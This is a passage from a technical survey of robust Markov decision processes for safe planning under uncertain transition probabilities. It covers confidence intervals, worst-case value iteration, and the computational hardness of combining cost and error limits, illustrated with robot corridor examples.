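In *What Are the Odds?*, Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024) compared such bounds for statistical model checking, which estimates the properties of a system from simulated runs. Exact intervals reduced the number of trials by a factor of only 1.28 on average, but the tests assumed the worst case, a frequency of one half. The gain is far larger for small probabilities, and error probabilities are usually small. They also warn against several popular intervals that fall short of their stated confidence for some values of $p$. One of them, the Wald interval, has zero width when no errors occur,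 so after a single error-free trial it would put the error probability at exactly zero.

### From one interval to a whole model

A guarantee for a policy requires all the intervals to be correct at once. The probability that at least one fails is at most the sum of their failure rates, so the usual method divides $\beta$ equally among them. Each corridor has only two outcomes, so an interval for the probability of an accident also determines the interval for reaching the goal. The planner needs two intervals, one per corridor, each with a failure rate of 0.025.

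| What the planner wants to show | Failure rate for this interval | Method | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short corridor: 0.10 ± 0.05 | 0.05 | Hoeffding | 738 |
| The same, with $\beta$ divided over 2 actions | 0.025 | Hoeffding | 877 |
| The same, with $\beta$ divided over 1,000 actions | 0.00005 | Hoeffding | 2,120 |
| Long corridor: at most 0.02, observed 0.01 | 0.05 | One-sided Hoeffding | 14,979 |
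| The same | 0.05 | Exact | 600 |
| The same, with $\beta$ divided over 2 actions | 0.025 | Exact | 800 |

The number of trials per state-action pair grows slowly with the size of the model, but the total grows faster. A model with 1,000 pairs needs about 2.1 million trials. Because the trials for each pair are separate, the resulting set of transition probabilities is rectangular.

A planner who recomputes the intervals as data arrive, and stops once they are good enough, risks an error at every check. *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger, 2019) therefore allows the first check a failure rate of $\beta/2$, the second $\beta/4$, and so on, so that the sum never exceeds $\beta$ however many checks the planner makes.

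An alternative to separate intervals is an $L_1$ ball, which bounds the whole distribution over next states. It contains every distribution whose absolute differences from the observed frequencies add up to at most

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{2\left(\ln(2^m-2) + \ln(1/\beta)\right)}{n}},$$

where $m$ is the number of possible next states. With two next states this is the Hoeffding interval again, because any error in one probability appears with the opposite sign in the other. With ten next states and $\beta = 0.05$, the same radius takes 2.7 times as many trials. *More for Less* (2023) reduces this cost by rewriting the model so that every action has only two possible next states. An $L_1$ ball also suits rare errors poorly. With a radius of 0.1, nature can raise the error probability of an action by 0.05, however rare the error was in the data.

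The planner can also save trials by estimating fewer probabilities. If a robot can stay within a group of states indefinitely and reach any of them from any other, the exact probabilities inside the group do not affect its best chance of reaching a goal. Meggendorfer and colleagues skip these estimates and merge chains of states. Combined with better intervals, these changes matched the precision of the standard method with 2 to 134 times fewer samples on nine benchmark tasks. In the best case, the method needed 455 samples instead of 61,140. These savings apply to the probability of reaching a state. If each step has a cost, a planner that also limits expected cost must still account for how long the robot spends inside the group.

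### Transitions that never appear in the data

A planner who allows for the possibility of an accident can bound its probability even if none has occurred. If the patrolling robot from the first section completes 10,000 laps without an accident, the probability of an accident is at most 0.0003 per lap, with 95% confidence. That limits the risk over 100 laps to about 3%. The bound is useless for an endless patrol, because an accident will eventually happen unless its probability per lap is exactly zero, and no finite number of accident-free laps can show that it is.

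*A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives an example in which an arbitrarily small error in the estimated transition probabilities can make an action appear optimal when it is certain to fail in the true model, even though another action is certain to keep the system safe forever. This happens because the error adds a transition that the true model lacks.

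Unseen transitions also prevent the planner from proving that a policy will succeed. Akshay, Bansal and Mahla (2026), in *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs*, consider a fixed policy and ask whether samples can prove that it reaches a target with certainty. In their three-state example, the policy depends on a single transition with probability $\varepsilon$. Until this transition occurs, the data look the same as if the target were unreachable. In the simplest version, observing it with probability at least $1-\beta$ takes at least

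$$n \ge \frac{\ln \beta}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)}$$

trials, which is about three million for $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$ and $\beta = 0.05$. Since $\varepsilon$ can be arbitrarily small, no number of trials calculated only from $\beta$ and the size of the model is always enough. The same obstacle applies to checking a proof that somebody else supplies.

Methods therefore assume that the planner knows either the support or a positive lower bound $p_{\min}$ on the non-zero transition probabilities. According to *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023), Fu and Topcu (2014) assumed a known graph, and Brázdil and colleagues (2014) assumed a known smallest probability.

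Knowing $p_{\min}$ helps because a possible next state can then stay hidden through $n$ trials with probability at most $(1-p_{\min})^n$. To push this below 0.05, the planner needs 299 trials if $p_{\min} = 0.01$ and about 300,000 if it is $10^{-5}$. Another test adds up the lower bounds for all next states seen so far. Once the sum exceeds $1-p_{\min}$, there is no room for another one. (Meggendorfer and colleagues describe this test but print $p_{\min}$ where the argument needs $1-p_{\min}$.)

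While data are limited, the planner can assume that any probability its lower bounds leave unassigned goes to the worst outcome. Ashok and colleagues give an example with five trials, four of which ended in a dead end. If the bound may fail with probability 0.1, the probability of the dead end is at least 0.32, so the chance of reaching the goal is at most 0.68. A planner limiting the error probability would count all the unassigned probability as leading to an error.

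Knowing more about the support makes the bounds much tighter in practice. Ashok and colleagues ran their algorithm for up to 30 minutes on 16 benchmarks, once with the number of possible next states known for each action and once with only $p_{\min}$. For a consensus protocol, the interval for the probability of success was 0.009 wide in the first case and 0.171 in the second. For a wireless network protocol, the widths were 0 and 0.87. On five benchmarks, the algorithm gave no information with only $p_{\min}$.

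The assumption is reasonable if the model comes from computer code or from chemistry with known reaction rates, but nobody can look up $p_{\min}$ for a robot in a building. Recent work has not removed this difficulty. *Robust PAC Learning of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2026) takes the support as an input, and one step of its implementation gives every possible transition a probability of at least $10^{-5}$. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) instead guesses $p_{\min}$ and halves the guess at every stage. The guess eventually falls below the true value, and with probability 1 the algorithm eventually produces only optimal policies. But the user cannot tell when the guess is low enough, so the algorithm provides no certificate when it stops.

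### Intervals that adapt to new data

Hoeffding and exact intervals assume that the true probabilities stay the same throughout the trials. Suilen, Parker and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes*, developed intervals that can follow a change. Each interval $[l,u]$ has a strength $n_0$, which works like a number of earlier trials. After $N$ new trials with $k$ occurrences, the new bounds are

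$$l' = \frac{n_0\, l + k}{n_0 + N}, \qquad u' = \frac{n_0\, u + k}{n_0 + N}.$$

The strength is a range. The method uses its upper end if the new frequencies agree with the current bounds and its lower end if they conflict, so conflicting data get more weight. It then adds $N$ to both ends.

Suppose the planner starts with the interval [0.0001, 0.9999] for the probability of an accident in the short corridor and a strength of 5 to 10, as in the experiments. After 10 accidents in 100 trials, the interval is [0.091, 0.182]. If the floor then becomes slippery and there are 30 accidents in the next 100 trials, the interval moves to [0.193, 0.239], entirely above the previous one.

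Suilen and colleagues tested the method on six problems, including a betting game, a slippery grid and a chain of 30 states in which a failure sends the agent back to the start, and repeated each experiment 100 times. In every problem, the adaptive intervals were the first to yield an optimal policy, though in some Hoeffding intervals did about as well. In the chain, bad early estimates temporarily made both methods choose wrong actions. Both recovered within about 100 runs, while UCRL2, an established reinforcement learning algorithm, needed more than 100,000. In another test, the probabilities in the chain changed so that the best action became the worst. With a cap on the strength, only the adaptive intervals led to optimal policies both before and after the change.

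These results concern the quality of the policy, and the intervals have no guaranteed failure rate. Starting from a strength of 10, their width shrinks roughly as $10/N$, but the typical error of a frequency shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{N}$, so with enough data the interval becomes much narrower than the remaining error. If the true probability is 0.10, a batch of 10,000 trials gives an interval about 0.001 wide, and in about 39% of such batches the whole interval lies below the true value. A planner with a strict limit on the error probability cannot rely on these intervals.

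The same paper offers Hoeffding intervals as an option with a guarantee, but the printed formula does not provide that guarantee. It divides the half-width $h$ by the number of transitions, which narrows the intervals as the model grows. The guarantee requires dividing the failure rate instead, which widens them. The formula also centres each interval on a Bayesian estimate, whereas Hoeffding's inequality applies to the observed frequency.

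### Intervals from a continuous system

Many systems have no natural finite set of states. A drone, for example, has a continuous position and velocity, and gusts of wind disturb it in ways nobody can describe exactly. In *Sampling-Based Robust Control of Autonomous Systems with Non-Gaussian Noise*, Badings, Abate and colleagues (2021) turn such a system into an interval MDP. They assume that the next position and velocity are a linear function of the current ones and the control input, plus random noise with an unknown distribution.

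The planner divides the space into regions, which become the states. Each action aims at a target point, usually the centre of a region. An action is available in a region only if, from every point there, some control input would bring the drone exactly to the target without noise. The drone's next position is therefore the target plus the noise. To estimate the transition probabilities, the planner adds recorded noise samples to the target and counts how many land in each region. It can use the same samples for every action because the noise does not depend on the drone's position.

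The planner computes the policy with the highest worst-case probability of reaching the goal safely within a fixed number of steps. If this probability is too low, it collects more samples and recomputes the policy. Because each action works from every point of its region, the guarantee for the interval MDP also holds for the drone.

The intervals can be tighter than in the original method. Meggendorfer and colleagues proved that the bound in the 2023 journal version equals the exact interval with the failure rate divided by the number of samples. The bound is valid but wider than necessary, so replacing it with the exact interval can give a stronger result from the same data.

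*Efficient Strategy Synthesis for Switched Stochastic Systems with Distributional Uncertainty* (Gracia, Boskos and colleagues, 2022) starts with an ambiguity set of noise distributions. The set contains every distribution within a certain radius of the nominal one in Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. The paper then converts this set into an ambiguity set for the transition probabilities. The models in the converted set need not have the same support, which is useful when recorded noise never reaches the extremes that real noise can. The user can choose a larger radius to allow for later changes in the noise, but the guarantee holds only if the true noise distribution stays in the original set.

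### From the data to a guarantee

Let $P^*$ be the true transition probabilities, $\mathcal{P}_D$ the ambiguity set built from the data $D$, and $\pi_D$ the policy that the planner computes. The statistics ensure that $P^*$ lies in $\mathcal{P}_D$ with probability at least $1-\beta$. The planner ensures that $R(\pi_D,P) \le \delta$ for every $P$ in $\mathcal{P}_D$. Together, these give

$$\Pr\nolimits_D\big[\,R(\pi_D,P^*) \le \delta\,\big] \ge 1-\beta .$$

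The two probabilities concern different things. $\beta$ is the chance that the data mislead the planner, and $\delta$ limits the chance of an error in a run if they do not. If they do, the error probability could be as high as 1. Averaged over data sets, it is therefore at most

$$(1-\beta)\,\delta + \beta \;\le\; \beta + \delta .$$

With $\beta = \delta = 0.05$, this average can reach 0.0975, almost twice the limit. With $\beta = 0.001$, it is at most 0.051. Making $\beta$ small takes relatively few extra trials, so it makes sense to choose a value far below $\delta$.

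In the corridor example, the upper bounds are 0.15 and 0.02. The robot may take the short corridor with probability at most 0.231, because $0.231 \times 0.15 + 0.769 \times 0.02 = 0.05$. At that probability, its expected cost is 8.15, compared with 6.44 for the policy computed from the nominal model. If the true probabilities were at their upper bounds, the nominal model's policy would have an error probability of 0.078.

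The guarantee holds for any policy the planner selects after looking at the data, because the set covers all the transition probabilities at once. For the same reason, a limit on expected cost needs no separate share of $\beta$. A planner who has already fixed a policy can test it with far less data by performing complete runs and counting the failures. If 59 independent new runs all end safely, the error probability is below 0.05 with 95% confidence. But this test certifies only that policy, and it cannot use the data that helped to select the policy.

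The failure rate $\beta$ describes the procedure before the data arrive, so it is not the probability that a particular computed policy breaks the limit. Calculating that probability would require a prior distribution over models.

The guarantee also does not cover mistakes in the set-up. Trials in a simulator certify the policy only for that simulator, and a guarantee from trials in a real building no longer applies once someone has moved the furniture. The states must also include everything that affects the next step. Suppose the short corridor has an error probability of 0.02 when the floor is dry and 0.18 when it is wet, and the floor is wet half the time. If the model leaves out the floor's condition, 738 trials on randomly chosen days will probably give an interval close to [0.05, 0.15]. That interval is correct for an average day, but the error probability on every wet day is above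 its upper bound. More trials would only narrow the interval around the average of 0.10.

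## How is the worst case of a single quantity computed?

An ambiguity set usually contains infinitely many models, so the planner cannot evaluate a policy in each one. If the set is rectangular and only one quantity matters, robust dynamic programming can compute the worst case without doing so. It works backwards from the end of the run and solves one small problem for each state and action.

### The robust Bellman equation

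Let $V(s)$ be the lowest expected cost, from state $s$ to the end of the run, that the planner can guarantee against every model in the set. It satisfies the robust Bellman equation

$$V(s) = \min_{a} \Big\{ c(s,a) + \max_{p \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} p(s')\,V(s') \Big\},$$

where $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ contains the possible distributions over next states for action $a$ in state $s$. In an ordinary MDP this set has only one member, and the maximum disappears.

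The proof is by induction on the number of steps left. Suppose $V_{k-1}(s')$ is the guaranteed cost from each state $s'$ with $k-1$ steps left. With $k$ steps left, the planner picks an action $a$ in state $s$ and nature picks a distribution $p$ from $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$. In a rectangular set, this choice does not restrict nature's choices in other states, so nature can still force the full cost $V_{k-1}(s')$ after every transition. The worst-case expected cost of $a$ is therefore $c(s,a) + \max_{p \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} p(s')V_{k-1}(s')$. If the choices were linked, the worst distribution in one state might rule out the worst one in another, and the equation would overstate the worst case.

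Nilim and El Ghaoui prove this recursion for a fixed number of steps and for discounted costs over an infinite run. To evaluate a given policy instead of finding the best one, the planner replaces the minimum over actions with the average over the actions the policy uses. A single action always achieves the minimum, so a planner controlling only one quantity does not need to randomise.

Suilen, Badings and colleagues, crediting Iyengar, point out that the linear programs for ordinary MDPs do not extend to robust MDPs. One such program finds the largest $V$ that satisfies $V(s) \le c(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)V(s')$ for every state and action. In the robust version, the inequality only has to hold for some $p$ in the uncertainty set, and this choice between alternatives generally makes the feasible region non-convex.

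### Nature's problem for intervals

The maximum over $p$ is called the inner problem. For an interval MDP, a simple algorithm solves it:

1. Give every possible next state its lower bound, and note how much probability is left over.
2. Sort the next states by value, from worst to best for the planner.
3. Raise the worst one to its upper bound, then the next worst, and so on until nothing is left over.

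The resulting distribution maximizes the sum because any other distribution can be made worse. If the probability of a worse next state is below its upper bound and that of a better one is above its lower bound, moving a little probability from the better state to the worse one raises the sum.

Suppose the push at the jamming door has uncertain probabilities, and nature chooses them to maximize the error probability. Falling down the stairs has value 1, and reaching the goal has value 0. If the door stays shut, the robot pushes again, and the current estimate of its error probability is the nominal 0.04.

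| Next state | Value | Interval | Nominal probability | Nature's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stairs | 1 | [0.005, 0.02] | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Door still shut | 0.04 | [0.70, 0.78] | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Goal | 0 | [0.20, 0.30] | 0.24 | 0.20 |

The lower bounds add up to 0.905, which leaves 0.095 of probability to assign. The first 0.015 goes to the stairs and the remaining 0.08 goes to the shut door, so the goal stays at its lower bound. The new estimate is $0.02 \times 1 + 0.78 \times 0.04 = 0.0512$. The next update uses 0.0512 as the value of the shut door, and the estimates converge to $0.02/(1-0.78) = 0.091$. The worst-case error probability is more than twice the nominal one.

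Only the order of the values affects nature's choice, so sorting takes up most of the computing time. A similar method works for $L_1$ balls of radius $r$, where nature moves up to $r/2$ of probability to the worst next state, taking it from the best states first. Nilim and El Ghaoui warn that intervals can describe statistical uncertainty poorly and lead to very conservative policies. They prefer sets based on the likelihood of the data, for which the inner problem reduces to minimising a convex function of one variable.

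### Stopping too early

Computing $V$ by repeated updates is called value iteration. With a discount factor $\gamma$, each update multiplies the largest remaining error by at most $\gamma$. If the last update changed no value by more than $d$, the remaining error is at most $\gamma d/(1-\gamma)$, so the planner can stop once this bound is small enough.

Error probabilities have no discount. Their equation is

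$$R(s) = \min_{a}\, \max_{p \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} p(s')\,R(s'),$$

with $R = 1$ in error states and $R = 0$ in the goal. If the updates start from 0 in all other states, the value after $k$ rounds is the error probability within $k$ steps. It is never too high, but it can be far too low, even when it has almost stopped changing.

Haddad and Monmege (2016), in *Interval Iteration Algorithm for MDPs and IMDPs*, show how large the error can be, even in a single known model. In their example, a run starts in the middle of a line of 21 states and moves left or right with equal probability. Each later step either continues in the same direction or returns to the start, again with equal probability. By symmetry, the probability of reaching the left end is 0.5, but the value of the starting state stays at 0 for nine rounds and then rises to $1/2^{10}$. The model checker PRISM, set to stop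 when values changed by less than 0.001, reported a probability of 0.00098 and gave no warning. A rule based on relative changes stopped after 780 rounds, at 0.198. If the left end were an error state, a planner using the estimate of 0.00098 and an error limit of 0.05 would have accepted a policy that fails half the time.

Haddad and Monmege's remedy, interval iteration, adds a second sequence that starts from 1 and approaches the answer from above. The algorithm stops when the two sequences are close enough. In the example, this took 10,548 rounds and gave the interval from 0.4995 to 0.5005. A planner with a safety limit should compare the upper end with $\delta$. The method can be slow, since adding one state at each end of this line roughly doubles the number of rounds.

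### Loops and graph analysis

The upper sequence can get stuck above the correct value if the planner can stay in a loop forever. Suppose a robot in a lobby can either wait or cross a stairwell, where the worst-case error probability is 0.02. The equation for the lobby is $R = \min(R, 0.02)$, and every number from 0 to 0.02 satisfies it. The correct value is 0, because a robot that waits forever never falls. The upper sequence starts from 1 and stops at 0.02, so it never meets the lower sequence, which starts from 0 and stays there.

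The planner can avoid this by first finding the states where the error probability is exactly 0 or 1. It starts with the set of error states and repeatedly adds every state in which all actions have a possible transition into the set, until there is nothing left to add. Every state outside the final set has an action that is certain to keep the run outside, so its error probability is 0. If no sequence of actions can lead from a state to one of these safe states, an error is certain from that state. The analysis uses only the support, so it is valid for all models if they share the same support.

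The planner fixes these values and applies interval iteration to the remaining states. Every policy that starts in one of the remaining states eventually reaches a state with a fixed value, whatever transition probabilities nature chooses. The equation therefore has only one solution, and both sequences converge to it.

A planner that maximises the probability of reaching the goal needs a different repair. In the lobby, the equation becomes $V = \max(V, 0.98)$, and the upper sequence stays at 1 instead of falling to 0.98. Haddad and Monmege merge all the states of such a loop into one and keep only the actions that can leave it. But their extension to interval MDPs lets the policy choose the transition probabilities, so it computes the best case, not the worst. *Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) provides stopping criteria for total rewards when an adversary chooses the transition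 probabilities from arbitrary ambiguity sets. *Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Concurrent Stochastic Reachability and Safety Games* (2025) provides them for games in which both players choose at once, by lowering the upper bounds inside a loop to the best value attainable on leaving it.

Without a common support, nature can also choose which transitions exist. Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *Qualitative Analysis of ω-Regular Objectives on Robust MDPs*, give an algorithm that decides whether the planner can reach a target with probability 1 in this case. The algorithm finds the states from which nature can rule out reaching the target, then the states from which nature can give the run some chance of entering the first group. It deletes both groups and every action that might lead to them, then repeats. When nothing is left to delete, a single stationary policy has some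 minimum chance of reaching the target from every remaining state. Because these chances recur indefinitely until the run reaches the target, it does so with probability 1.

The number of checks grows no faster than the cube of the number of states. In tests on slippery grids and standard benchmark models, with $L_1$ and $L_\infty$ sets and a one-minute time limit, the algorithm solved 283 of 288 problems. An earlier method, which solves the more general problem of computing long-run average rewards, solved 81. The new algorithm does not calculate probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, so a planner with a limit such as $\delta = 0.05$ still needs value iteration.

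### When static and dynamic nature agree

The robust Bellman equation describes dynamic nature, which may choose new probabilities at every step. For a single quantity over an unlimited run, static nature, which chooses once and keeps its choice, can do just as much harm. Let $P^*$ consist of nature's worst choice for each state and action under the solution $V$. Fixing these choices removes the maximum, so $V$ also solves the ordinary Bellman equation for $P^*$. If that equation has only one solution, $V$ is the lowest cost achievable in $P^*$, even for a planner who knows the model. Static nature can therefore force the cost $V$ by choosing $P^*$.

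The same argument shows that remembering the past does not improve the guarantee. Memory helped in the earlier example of the fork with two possible models because one of the two actions had to be good. That set of models is not rectangular. A rectangular set that allowed each action to be bad would also allow both to be bad, and then there would be nothing useful to learn.

Nilim and El Ghaoui prove the equality for discounted costs. *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) proves that nature also has an optimal fixed choice for undiscounted reachability, if the intervals are rectangular and all models share the same support. The theorem covers two-player games, and a planning problem is the special case in which one player has no choices.

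With a fixed number of steps, the two kinds of nature can differ, because the worst outcome may depend on how much time is left. Suppose a robot at a junction stays there with probability 0.5 at each step and otherwise slides onto a ramp or a long slope. The probabilities of sliding onto the ramp and onto the slope are each between 0.1 and 0.4, and they add up to 0.5. On the ramp, the robot falls at the next step with probability 0.5 and is safe otherwise. On the slope, it always falls, but only after two steps.

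Over three steps, the worst case under dynamic nature makes the slope more likely at the first step and the ramp more likely at the second, when the slope would take too long. The probability of a fall is then 0.55. Under static nature, the probabilities must stay the same at every step, and the worst case is only 0.475. Without a time limit, the slope is always worse than the ramp, so dynamic and static nature both give 0.9. For discounted costs, Nilim and El Ghaoui show that the difference between the two worst cases shrinks geometrically as the number of steps grows.

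### The corridor example

These tools can still solve the corridor example, even though it has a limit on the error probability as well as a cost. The worst case is 0.15 for the short corridor and 0.02 for the long one, however often the robot takes each. The policy computed from these upper bounds in the previous section is therefore the robust optimum.

| | Optimal for the nominal model | Robust |
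|---|---|---|
| Share of the short corridor | 0.444 | 0.231 |
| Expected cost | 6.44 | 8.15 |
| Error probability in the nominal model | 0.050 | 0.031 |
| Worst-case error probability | 0.078 | 0.050 |

The robust policy costs 1.71 more. If the nominal model is correct, its error probability is only 3.1%, so part of the permitted risk goes unused. Raising the error limit by one percentage point reduces the cost by about 0.62 units, compared with 0.89 in the nominal model, because each use of the short corridor takes up more of the limit.

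The example is easy because the uncertain probabilities do not affect the cost. The worst case is therefore the model that maximises the error probability, and this model is the same for every policy. The planner can put it into the linear program for known probabilities and solve that as before. If the uncertain probabilities also affected the cost, as at the jamming door, there might be no single worst-case model to put in.

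### How much computing does it take?

An approximate answer takes little more work than in an ordinary MDP if the inner problem, finding the worst transition probabilities in the uncertainty set, is easy to solve. Nilim and El Ghaoui find a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum for discounted costs and their likelihood-based sets, and robustness increases the number of operations only by a factor of order $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. Suilen, Badings and colleagues report that even evaluating a fixed policy is NP-hard for general non-convex sets, including rectangular ones.

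Exact answers are harder to analyse. Linear programming solves ordinary MDPs in polynomial time, and in 2011 Yinyu Ye proved that policy iteration is strongly polynomial for any fixed discount factor. Its number of arithmetic operations is therefore bounded by a polynomial in the number of states and actions, however many digits the costs and probabilities have. *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for L∞ Robust MDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, January 2026) extended this result to rectangular $L_\infty$ sets, in which each transition probability may differ from its nominal value by at most a fixed amount that is the same for all next states of a given state and action. Hoeffding intervals around observed frequencies have this form, but exact intervals generally do not, because their widths vary with the frequency.

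Robust policy iteration starts with any policy and finds nature's worst response to it. It then switches each state to the action with the lowest worst-case cost and repeats both steps until the policy stops changing. It finds nature's response with a second policy iteration, which improves nature's choices by sorting the next states.

The proof for the planner's part looks at the action that loses most compared with the optimal one. The total error shrinks by a factor of at least $\gamma$ per round, so after a limited number of rounds it is too small for the policy to still use that action. With $n$ states and $m$ actions, the number of rounds is at most of order

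$$n\,m\,\frac{\log(1-\gamma)}{\log \gamma}.$$

Nature's part is harder because the sorting algorithm can produce exponentially many distributions. Asadi and colleagues measure how much probability nature has left to move between two next states. They show that this amount must keep halving but can take only polynomially many orders of magnitude. Shortly afterwards, Aletheia, an AI agent for mathematics at Google DeepMind, independently proved a stronger version of the underlying combinatorial theorem.

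The paper also corrects a 2021 claim by Behzadian, Petrik and Ho, who stated without proof that a polynomial-time bound follows from a result on stochastic games. The known translation into such a game gives nature one action for every corner of each ambiguity set. An $L_\infty$ set can have exponentially many corners, so the game can be exponentially larger than the original problem.

The new bound holds only for a fixed discount factor. The fraction in the formula is about 460 for $\gamma = 0.99$ and 6,900 for $\gamma = 0.999$, and it grows without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. The theorem therefore gives no bound for undiscounted error probabilities.

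## Why is it harder to guarantee both limits than one?

If expected cost and error probability both have limits, a single policy must meet both limits even in the worst case for each. The model with the highest expected cost may not be the one with the highest error probability, as in the jamming door example.

Suppose a robot has only one action. It leads to the goal with probability 0.7, to an error with probability $e$ between 0.05 and 0.15, and otherwise to a detour that costs 10 and then reaches the goal. The detour has probability $0.3-e$, so the expected cost is $10(0.3-e) = 3-10e$.

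| Model | Error probability | Probability of the detour | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $e = 0.05$ | 0.05 | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| $e = 0.10$ | 0.10 | 0.20 | 2.0 |
| $e = 0.15$ | 0.15 | 0.15 | 1.5 |
| Worst case of each quantity | 0.15 | | 2.5 |

The worst error probability is 0.15 and the worst expected cost is 2.5, but no single model gives both, because the three outcomes would need probabilities of 0.7, 0.15 and 0.25, which add up to 1.1. With the limits $\delta = 0.15$ and $\kappa = 2$, the action is not acceptable, because it exceeds the cost limit in every model with $e$ below 0.10.

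Combining the two quantities into one weighted sum hides this conflict. For any weights $w_R$ and $w_C$ that are not negative,

$$\sup_{P}\,\big[w_R R(\pi,P) + w_C C(\pi,P)\big] \;\le\; w_R \sup_{P} R(\pi,P) + w_C \sup_{P} C(\pi,P).$$

The left side takes the worst case over models shared by both quantities, while the right side allows a different worst-case model for each. With weights of 0.95 on error and 0.05 on cost, the left side is 0.2175 in the example and the right side is 0.2675. The two sides are equal only if some model is the worst for every quantity with a positive weight (or if a sequence of models comes arbitrarily close to this). The corridor example has such a model.

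### Why the program is no longer linear

The flow constraints for a known model contain the products $P(s' \mid s,a)\,x(s,a)$, in which only the expected count $x(s,a)$ is unknown. If $P$ is also uncertain, each product contains two unknowns.

For interval MDPs, a change of variables seems to solve the problem. Let $y(s,a,s')$ be the expected number of times a run moves from $s$ to $s'$ after action $a$. With lower and upper bounds $l$ and $u$ on the transition probability, the constraints become

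$$l\,x(s,a) \le y(s,a,s') \le u\,x(s,a), \qquad \sum_{s'} y(s,a,s') = x(s,a),$$

and everything is linear again. But the program now chooses the transition probabilities together with the policy, so it picks the ones that suit the planner. If it minimises the cost of the one-action example with an error limit of 0.10, it sets $e = 0.10$ and reports a cost of 2. The actual error probability could be 0.15.

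To cover the worst case, the planner needs separate counts $x^P$ for every model $P$, each with its own flow constraints. All of these counts must come from the same policy. For a stationary policy, this means that any two models $P$ and $Q$ must agree on how often the policy uses action $a$ relative to action $b$ in each state:

$$x^P(s,a)\,x^Q(s,b) = x^P(s,b)\,x^Q(s,a).$$

These equations multiply unknowns by unknowns, and their solutions generally do not form a convex set. The difficulty already appears with only two models.

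With a single quantity, the robust Bellman equation avoids these products, because a single action is best in each state and the probabilities $\pi(a \mid s)$ disappear. With two limits, the planner needs two value functions for the same policy:

$$V_C(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\Big[c(s,a) + \max_{p \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} p(s')\,V_C(s')\Big],$$

$$V_R(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\Big[\max_{p \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} p(s')\,V_R(s')\Big].$$

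The action with the lowest worst-case cost may have the highest worst-case risk, so the policy may need to randomise between actions. The unknown action probabilities $\pi$ then remain in the equations for both cost and risk, where they multiply the unknown values.

### Memory becomes useful

For a single quantity and a rectangular uncertainty set, a policy that remembers the past can guarantee no more than a stationary one, but this is no longer true with two limits.

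Suppose a robot enters a building and a crowd pushes it left with probability $p$, which is between 0.25 and 0.75, and otherwise right. The left passage has cost 10. The right passage has cost 0, but the robot falls there with probability 0.1. Both passages lead to the same hall, which has two exits. The fast exit has cost 0 and an error probability of 0.1, while the slow exit has cost 10 and is safe. The limit on the error probability is 0.1.

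A robot with memory takes the fast exit if it came from the left and the slow exit if it came from the right. Every run then passes exactly one dangerous place, so the error probability is 0.1 in every model. The expected cost is $10p + 0.9 \times 10(1-p) = 9 + p$, which is at most 9.75.

A stationary policy's choice depends only on the current state, the hall, so it must take the fast exit with the same probability $q$ in either case. Its error probability is highest when $p = 0.25$, where it equals $0.075 + 0.0925q$, so the error limit allows $q$ to be at most 0.27. With $q = 0.27$, the cost is highest when $p = 0.75$, where it is 14.6. A policy that also uses one fact about the past has a guaranteed cost one third lower.

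If $p$ were known, a stationary policy could do as well as one with memory. With $p = 0.5$, about 53% of the robots in the hall come from the left, so a stationary policy that takes the fast exit with probability 0.53 has the same error probability (0.1) and cost (9.5) as the policy with memory. But this share depends on the model. Over the whole ambiguity set, that stationary policy has a worst-case error probability of 0.124 and a worst-case cost of 12.1.

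### What the hardness results cover

Two papers prove that guaranteeing several limits at once is computationally hard, but in both proofs the number of limits grows with the size of the problem.

*Multi-objective Robust Strategy Synthesis for Interval Markov Decision Processes* (Hahn, Hashemi et al., 2017) shows that the problem is PSPACE-hard for interval MDPs. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input. It includes NP, and most computer scientists believe it is larger.

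The proof starts from the problem of deciding whether a policy in an ordinary MDP can, with probability 1, visit every one of several given sets of target states. Randour, Raskin and Sankur proved in 2015 that this problem is PSPACE-complete and that the policy may need exponential memory. Hahn and colleagues turn the ordinary MDP into an interval MDP with the same answer by replacing every transition probability $p$ with the interval $[p,p]$.

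The difficulty comes from the number of targets. A run can pass through a series of yes-or-no choices, some made by the planner and the others at random, with each choice leading past certain targets. To be sure of visiting every target, the planner has to base each choice on all the random outcomes so far. Logical formulas that alternate between "for some" and "for every" have the same structure, and deciding whether they are true is the standard PSPACE-complete problem.

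This result does not show the effect of uncertain probabilities, because the proof uses models with known probabilities. It also does not apply to a planner with one cost limit and one error limit. If every interval is a single point, that planner can solve the linear program for known models in polynomial time.

*Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) proves a result that does depend on uncertainty. It is NP-hard to decide whether any stationary policy satisfies a set of robust limits on discounted cost, even if the ambiguity set is rectangular. The proof uses 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for each variable so that every clause in a list holds. A clause such as "$x_1$ is true, or $x_2$ is false, or $x_3$ is true" holds if at least one of its three parts does.

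In the constructed MDP, nature first picks a clause. The policy then picks one of the three variables in that clause and moves to the variable's state, where the run stays forever. At every step there, the policy chooses "true" or "false". Because the policy is stationary, it must treat a variable the same way whichever clause led to it.

Each clause has its own cost function and limit. With a discount factor of 0.9, a clause's cost function is 0.909 in that clause's state and 0 in the states of other clauses. In the states of the clause's three variables, it is 0.909 per step if the choice fits the clause and 1 if it does not. The total cost is at least 9.09 from the clause's own state and at most 9 from any other clause's state, so nature's worst choice for each cost function is always the matching clause.

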